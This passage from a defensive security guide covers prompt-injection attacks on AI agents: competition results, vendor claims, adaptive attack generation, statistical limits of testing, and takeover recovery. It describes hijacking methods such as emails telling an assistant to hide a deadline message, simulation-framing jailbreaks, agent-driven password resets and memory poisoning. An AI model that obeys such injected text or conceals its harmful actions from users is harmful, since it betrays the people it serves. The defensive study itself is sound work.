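The definition of success can change the measured success rate several-fold. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the concealment rule, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter of harmful actions met the rule, so its published rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figure is more useful to an owner who mainly wants to prevent theft.

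Finally, a test must also measure how much useful work the agent still does, since an agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of 0%. Ma and colleagues found that agents protected by PIGuard, an input classifier, completed a quarter to a half fewer normal tasks. Classifiers caused almost no such loss in tests by He and colleagues on a different model, so buyers should measure the loss on their own tasks.

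### The 2026 competition

In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with AISI and several AI companies. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or home controls, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The published rates exclude four scenarios from an initial round.

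Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, while Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%. Anthropic's three models had rates of 1.3% (Haiku 4.5), 1.0% (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5% (Opus 4.5). Participants still found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.8%), then against those operating a computer (3.1%) and those writing code (2.5%). Opus 4.5, however, was more vulnerable when operating a computer than when using tools.

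Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A company that tests a strong model only with attacks developed on weak ones will therefore learn little about how well its defences hold.

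One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. Between them, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A test's result can therefore depend heavily on whether one or two very skilled people take part.

Attackers in the competition could submit one piece of text, and the agent had one turn to respond, in which it could call several tools. Participants couldn't answer a refusal with a second message or spread an attack over several sessions. Repetition helped ClawWorm considerably, so the rates may understate what a patient attacker could do. They may also overstate the risk from real attackers, who rarely see the conversation they are trying to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, which seems too strong, because better attackers might have found more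 successful attacks.

### What developers publish

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the competition. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results for three kinds of agent. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, where it reasons before answering.

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Tries, with extra safeguards | Scenarios, with extra safeguards |
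|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The extra safeguards were probes that look for injected instructions in tool results. For browsing, they also included auto mode. The coding test was easier on Opus 5 than it looks, because Anthropic had trained the automated attacker on earlier models.

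A good result in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment, but that when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

Anthropic and OpenAI also report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using attacks saved from Gray Swan's competitions. Anthropic gives 2.0% for Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives 8.5% for Astra. These numbers don't show that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, because the tests differed. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and tested its models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI used 1,810 and tested a version of Astra that had them. Even for the same older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reports 20.0% and OpenAI reports 27.0%.

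Developers report failure rates for direct and indirect injection separately, and the two can differ greatly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% when the user wrote the attack and 3.77% when it arrived through a tool. The second rate is about 75 times the first, so a vendor who quoted only the first would understate the risk to an agent that reads email.

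In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate within 15 attacks, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A common test is a better basis for choosing between models than two developers' own documents. Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations itself, though it also supplies testing tools to developers such as Anthropic.

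### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results in earlier sections, has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Its standard attack always uses the same wording, so a defence can do well by recognising that wording even if it can't stop the same request in other words. The model may also resist the attack without help. The standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any product tested on that model would seem to work.

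Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. Anthropic stopped reporting one called ART because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The saved attacks from Gray Swan's competitions are more recent, but nobody revised them in response to Opus 5 or Astra.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many published defences failed once attackers who understood them could adapt their attacks. People had helped to write many of those attacks, which makes the test hard to repeat. Ma and colleagues have since automated the process with AutoDojo:

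1. The program tries a few existing injections on the defended agent and ranks them by how often they work.
2. A language model studies the ranking and suggests why some failed.
3. It writes a new injection, and the program tests it and adds it to the ranking.
4. After six rounds, the program keeps the best new injection.

The table shows the results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
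|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current agents should do better. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was only 4.6%. The direction of the change is more informative than the numbers.

Adaptive attacks vary greatly in strength, so a vendor's statement that it used them isn't enough to show that a defence holds. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same number of tries as AutoDojo. Against DataFilter, the best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time, less often than the fixed attack.

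The success rate of an attack also depends on how precisely the user words the request. AutoDojo's rate against PIGuard was 17.3% when the user specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% when they left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. A vendor could therefore lower its published rate by testing only precise requests.

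CaMeL held up well, as did ROPE, another defence that tracks where data comes from. This is expected, because rewording an injection doesn't change its source. However, some of the researchers who ran the test also developed ROPE, and AutoDojo's attacker doesn't know which defence it faces. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test for such systems, in which the attacker knows the security policy. The attacker can forge the labels that show where data came from, if outsiders can influence them, or try to persuade the user to approve a bad action. Testers would also count how often the system asks for approval.

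### From one try to many

Suppose each try has a 0.5% chance of success and the tries are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance that 250 tries all fail is 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 29%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − 0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 71%

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
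| 250 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Real tries aren't independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. When Opus 5 operated a computer, about 15 of 2,800 tries (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the tries had been independent, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. For the same reason, the measured success rate over 100 tries against Opus 4.5 was only 63%. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, which would give about 99% over 100 independent tries.

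Attackers can succeed more often as they learn. In the competition, successes against several models rose faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a good method and were reusing it. Outside a test, however, the owner might notice the failed attempts and block the attacker.

The 71% is therefore only a rough guide to what one persistent attacker could achieve. The average number of successes is more reliable because it doesn't assume the tries are independent. With a 0.5% chance of success each, 250 tries produce 1.25 successes on average, even if the successes are clustered. This average is the more useful figure when an attacker puts one injection on a web page that 250 agents read.

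### What zero successes prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, it is approximately:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A test of 100 attack attempts with no successes rules out success rates above about 3%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a vendor needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes, and a claim of below 0.01% needs about 30,000.

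The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's browsing test, in which no attack succeeded. Attackers made ten tries in each of 129 scenarios. If those 1,290 tries were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.23%. They almost certainly weren't, since without the extra safeguards about 48 successes came from only 11 scenarios. Counting each scenario once is safer and gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 129, or 2.3% of scenarios. The result is very good, but it's still compatible with an attack working in one scenario out of 50.

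Repeated attacks create a similar problem. Three thousand rewordings of one trick, the kind of collection Zorz warns about, are closer to one test than to 3,000. The formula also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a method that nobody has tried.

### Testing what prompt benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks like AutoDojo assume that nobody has tampered with the model, the harness or the defence, so they can't show whether the owner would notice a new hook in the settings or an altered chat template. The owner can test this by planting a harmless marker in each place an attacker might change and recording which control detects it.

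| Place | Harmless marker | Controls that might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note asking the agent to end its replies with an invented word | Approval before saving; a record of each note's source |
| Settings | A hook that adds a line to a log file when a session starts | Write protection; a hash check |
| Package | A private package whose installation script creates an empty file | A ban on installation scripts; a list of approved packages |
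| Model file | A chat template that tells the model to use an invented word | A signature or hash check; comparison with the publisher's template |

The tester should run the test on a copy of the system that has no real credentials, and should list every marker so that all of them can be removed afterwards. For each marker, the tester records whether a control blocked it, whether anyone received an alert and how long the alert took to arrive. They also start a new session to see whether the marker took effect.

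When one control stops an attack, the controls behind it go untested and could be broken. If write protection blocks the hook, an administrator should add the hook by hand to see whether the hash check catches it. The tester should also plant the memory note twice, once through a web page the agent reads and once by editing the stored notes directly, as malware would.

The package also needs two versions. The first tries to create an empty file through an installation script. If blocking those scripts stops it, the team can try the second, which creates the file when a program loads the package. SANDWORM_MODE also ran at that point, which let it get around the block on scripts. If the second version's file appears, the team depends on its other controls, such as the sandbox, to contain a malicious package.

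Markers are a fair test of controls that detect changes, but not of scanners that look for malicious content, which may be right to ignore a harmless hook. A missed marker is more informative than a caught one, because a real attacker would try to make the change look normal. Owners should repeat the test after major updates to the harness, because these can change where it stores files or which settings it protects.

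### A checklist for vendors' claims

A buyer can ask the following questions about any claim that a product resists takeover. The right-hand column answers them for Anthropic's browsing result.

| Question | Answer for the Opus 5 browsing result |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the tester attack? | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can use a browser, with auto mode on |
| How did the attacks reach the agent? | Through web content that the agent read or saw in screenshots |
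| Did the attackers adapt to this defence? | They adapted to the model; Anthropic doesn't specify whether they also adapted to auto mode |
| How many tries did they have? | Ten in each of 129 scenarios |
| How many different methods did they use? | Anthropic gives no number |
| What counted as success? | A program checked whether the injection had worked |
| How high could the true rate be? | About 2.3% of similar scenarios |
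| How much normal work did the agent complete? | Anthropic gives no figure with this result |
| Who ran the test? | Anthropic |
| Did it cover tampering with memory, settings, packages or model files? | No |

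## Detecting a takeover and restoring the system

When an alert suggests that someone has tampered with an agent, the owner has to work out whether an attacker controls it, then restore the system without making the damage worse. This can be harder than with ordinary malware because much of the evidence may be text, and because some recent malware does more damage if the owner revokes the stolen credentials, which is the usual first response.

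### Why malware scanners miss a takeover by text

Antivirus software looks for malicious files and programs that behave suspiciously, but a takeover by text may involve neither. The only trace on the disk may be a sentence in a memory note. The harness is a program the owner installed, and the agent uses permissions it already had.

LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026) describes an attack on Claude in Chrome that Zenity Labs presented in August 2026. An email or calendar invitation hijacked the agent without a click from the user. The agent then requested password resets for the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts and read the codes in the victim's mailbox. Each service received a valid code that appeared to come from the account's owner, and there was no malicious file to detect.

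Malware can also leave little for a scanner to find. According to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the credential stealer in the August wave ran in memory and finished before the package was fully installed.

### Signs of a takeover and the logs that show them

It's often easier to look for what a captured agent does or changes. Each of these signs can also have an innocent cause.

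| Sign | Where to look | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction file or new hook | Version history; hash checks for files outside a repository | A colleague's edit |
| New model address | Settings file; proxy log | A new company gateway |
| Unfamiliar tool server | Settings file; harness log | A user trying out a tool |
| Unusual destination | Proxy log | A package that downloads from a new site |
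| Action unrelated to the user's request | Harness log of tool calls, read beside the user's messages | The agent misunderstood |
| New program that starts automatically | The operating system's startup items | Newly installed software |
| Unexpected repositories, packages or model use | GitHub and npm logs; the model provider's usage page | An automated job |

Attackers try to disguise these signs. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* reports that the Tensorlake malware added hooks to victims' repositories in commits labelled "chore: update dependencies", under a fake author name. Git accepts any author name, so an investigator should check GitHub's own log to see which account made the change. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes an earlier wave that disguised stolen data as routine monitoring traffic. Another campaign, GhostAction, sent data directly to an IP address,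 so a log of domain-name lookups would not have recorded the transfer.

The harness should log every tool call, every change to memory and the text the model had read before each one. Without that text, an investigator can tell that the agent installed a package but not which web page contained the instruction to do so. The security company Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) recommends keeping these logs where the agent can't alter them.

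Investigators can also trigger an attack by accident. Marinho (2026) points out in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that an engineer who copied an infected repository to study it could run the August worm by opening the folder. An AI agent asked to examine the folder could do the same. Logs may contain the malicious instructions too, so it's risky to have an agent with credentials summarise them. LMG Security recommends investigating on a machine that has no credentials for approving changes, deploying software or making payments.

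### How many alerts are false

A tool's detection rate for malicious text doesn't show how well it would detect a takeover already under way. Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request is a more direct check, but Choi and colleagues found that forged data can get past it too. Marinho published a free scanner for the August worm but doesn't give its detection or false-alarm rate.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts, because takeovers are rare. Let *p* be the share of sessions an attacker controls, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of clean sessions it flags by mistake. Then:

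share of alerts that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and an attacker controls one of them. A detector that catches 90% of takeovers and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions would raise about 100 false alerts a day, and only about one alert in 112 would be real. Catching every takeover would improve this only to one in 101. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, while still catching 90% of takeovers, would improve it to about one in 12.

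The most useful alerts are for events that rarely have an innocent cause. If a company has only one approved model address, any other address in a settings file deserves immediate attention. An unusual shell command is weaker evidence of a takeover, since coding agents run many unusual commands in normal use.

### When revoking a token deletes the victim's files

The malicious Tensorlake package from October installed a background service if it found a GitHub token on the developer's machine. According to StepSecurity, the service used the token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds for up to 24 hours. If GitHub rejected the token, the service deleted the user's home directory. A developer who responded to the theft by revoking the token could therefore lose their files about a minute later.

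The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) more cautiously reports that the Windows version ran code supplied by the attacker, which was likely destructive. Marinho says the same about the August worm and adds that the attacker could change the code remotely, so nobody could know in advance what it would do. Akamai had already described a similar service in the May wave.

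Leaving the token valid is also dangerous, because the attacker has a copy and can keep using it from another computer. On 8 October, the GhostAction attackers used one compromised GitHub account to add a credential-stealing program to 318 repositories in 16 minutes.

Disconnecting the infected machine mostly resolves this conflict. Marinho explains that the service reacts to a rejection from GitHub, and a machine without a network connection receives no reply. Someone could then revoke the token from another computer, as long as the infected machine stays offline until the service is gone. Marinho still recommends removing the service before revoking anything, which is safer if other infected machines may still be online.

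If nobody can reach the infected machine, the owner has to choose between revoking the token immediately and waiting to protect the developer's files. A token that can change a widely used package puts many other people at risk, so it's probably worth revoking even if the developer loses their files. If the token opens only a private test project, waiting a few hours may be reasonable. Suspending the developer's account instead wouldn't protect the files, because GitHub would probably reject the token then too.

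### The recovery order

This order follows Marinho's advice for the August worm, with memory added as a final step:

1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from the network but leave it on, because switching it off erases evidence in working memory. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, stop its sessions and scheduled tasks.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the logs, settings, memory and suspicious files without running any of them. The token monitor in the August worm deleted itself after about 24 hours, and its files included the time it started, which helps show how long the attacker had access.
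3. **Remove persistence.** Stop any malicious service, then delete its startup item and the hooks. Rebuilding the machine later won't remove hooks from shared repositories.
4. **Revoke credentials from a clean machine.** An infected one could steal the replacements. Marinho puts npm tokens first, because the worm uses them to spread.
5. **Rebuild from known-good copies.** The attacker's code may have made changes that nobody has found.
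6. **Restore memory selectively.** A poisoned note could otherwise hand the rebuilt agent back to the attacker.

The order of recovery steps also matters when the payload is text. In the Claude in Chrome attack, if a victim had reset their passwords by email before stopping the agent, the reset codes would have gone to a mailbox the agent could read.

Revoking one token may not end the attacker's access. Wes (2026) notes in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* that a chain of separate systems may accept the same token, so access can survive in one of them. The attacker may also have created new credentials, which the owner has to find and revoke. GhostAction searched old versions of files for keys that developers had deleted long ago, so those keys also need replacing.

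### Cleaning each component

Deleting a malicious package doesn't undo everything it did. VentureBeat notes that the May worm left a background service that survived a restart, in addition to its hooks.

LiteLLM had a similar problem on 21 October, when an attacker compromised it for the second time in 2026. StepSecurity reports that version 1.107.0 started a background program that checked every hour for new code to run. Removing the package didn't stop the program if it was already running.

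Ending the agent's session doesn't undo these changes either, so each component needs its own repair.

| Component | How to restore it | What a quicker fix can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Download them again and check the publisher's signature; if the publisher's own file has a backdoor, use a different model | Restarting the server reloads an altered file |
| Serving software | Rebuild it from a pinned version that predates the attack | Programs still running after an uninstall |
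| System prompt | Restore the approved text and remove the attacker's write access | The attacker can change the prompt again |
| Instruction files | Restore earlier versions on every branch and in home directories | Colleagues' copies of the project |
| Settings | Create new files from a trusted template for every agent on the machine | A changed model address beside the obvious bad hook |
| Tools and skills | Reinstall only what the agent needs, at checked versions | Scheduled tasks that the tool created |
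| Credentials | Revoke the old ones and issue new ones with fewer permissions | Credentials the attacker created |
| Host | Reinstall the operating system | Malicious files that aren't on any public list |

Malware can also remain in a tool after the agent's memory has been cleaned. In September, attackers added malware to a plugin that connects OpenClaw to a memory service. According to StepSecurity, the malware started whenever the agent retrieved a memory, and it received the text of the user's prompt. An owner who deleted every suspicious note but kept the plugin would still have been running the malware.

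### When nobody knows where the memories came from

If the agent records the source of each memory, the owner can delete the memories that came from the malicious page or session. Many agents don't record sources. The simplest alternative is to restore a backup from before the attack, but the owner has to know when the attack began, which can be hard to tell because a poisoned memory may have sat unused for months.

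Reading every note is slow and unreliable. At 20 seconds each, 2,000 notes would take about 11 hours. An attacker can also save many copies of a payload, as Yang and colleagues did. If there are ten copies and a reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising each one, the chance of missing at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

This assumes the reviewer judges each note independently. In practice, a reviewer who finds one copy can more easily search for similar ones, although an attacker can vary the wording.

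For a coding agent, it's usually best to start with an empty memory, because the code and its documentation contain most of what the agent needs. A personal assistant with years of useful notes is a harder case. Its owner could keep the old notes in a separate file that the agent can't read and copy back only facts they can confirm. Any note that contains an instruction or a web address, or changes where money goes, needs particular care.

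The owner shouldn't ask the captured agent to clean its own memory, because it would have to read the payload. Telling the agent to ignore suspicious notes is a poor substitute for removing them, as Huang and colleagues' tests of a similar reminder showed.

### From first alert to restored service

Suppose a company allows its coding agents to contact only one model address, and its proxy blocks a request from a developer's laptop to a different one. The blocked address is in the developer's project settings file, along with a hook the developer doesn't recognise.

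The security team disconnects her laptop, leaves it running, and tells her colleagues not to open the project. The team copies the settings file, the agent's memory and the logs. The project's history shows the hook was added on Monday afternoon under an unfamiliar author's name, but GitHub's log shows the change came from her colleague Tom's account.

Tom installed a malicious package on Monday, and his laptop is running a token monitor. If the team had revoked his token as soon as they saw his name, he would have lost his files. Instead, they disconnect his laptop, copy the monitor's files and then remove the monitor.

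The team now uses a clean computer to revoke Tom's npm and GitHub tokens, then every other credential on either laptop. These include Ines's login for the model, because the hook could have sent it elsewhere even though the proxy blocked one request. The team also checks whether anyone used Tom's account to publish packages or create repositories overnight.

They restore the project's settings on every branch to Monday morning's version, and everyone replaces their local copy. Both laptops get a fresh operating system. They give Ines's agent new settings from the company's template and restore its memory from Monday morning's backup, because the logs contain no sign of the attack before then.

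Before Ines uses the agent again, the team runs it in a sandbox with a temporary token. They check its hooks, tool servers and model address, then give it a routine bug to fix and compare its actions with the request. The agent returns to normal service on Wednesday. In an advisory on the May worm, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) recommends checking GitHub's logs daily for at least 30 days after replacing credentials.

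### Official guidance and reporting rules

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance whose co-authors include the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. As TinyFish quotes it, the guidance advises "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". TechInformed reports that it also tells organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks without broad access. This advice is mostly about preparation, but limiting an agent's permissions also reduces what must be repaired after a takeover.

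NIST's newest guidance deals more directly with stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) says organisations should log how tokens are used, watch for changes to permissions, and have a procedure for handling compromised tokens and signing keys. Cloud providers and their customers may have to revoke access and investigate together. NIST wrote the guidance for federal agencies and cloud providers, but says other organisations can use it.

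According to the National Law Review, a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity recommends that organizations keep an inventory of agents, keys and permissions, and that they include important suppliers in incident plans. Such an inventory would have helped on 18 October, when the coding agent OpenCode disclosed a breach affecting some users who had linked accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. StepSecurity says finding the affected developers is often the hardest step, because companies don't know who uses which agent.

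NIST is also developing security controls for AI systems, and accepted comments on an outline of one set until February 2026. Digital Health Insights reports that these controls are designed for organisations that already have an incident response process. A company therefore still needs its own plan for agent memory and settings.

NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, but data protection laws are binding. Tech Jacks Solutions says the May worm could trigger notification duties under the EU's GDPR and California's privacy law, the CCPA, if stolen tokens gave access to customer data. It says trade secrets in source code and infected packages sent to customers could also trigger these duties, which seems too broad because these laws protect personal data. Contracts or other rules may still require a company to warn its customers.

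Under the GDPR as adopted, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The team in the example should therefore check on Tuesday whether Tom's token could open customer records, before rebuilding the laptops.
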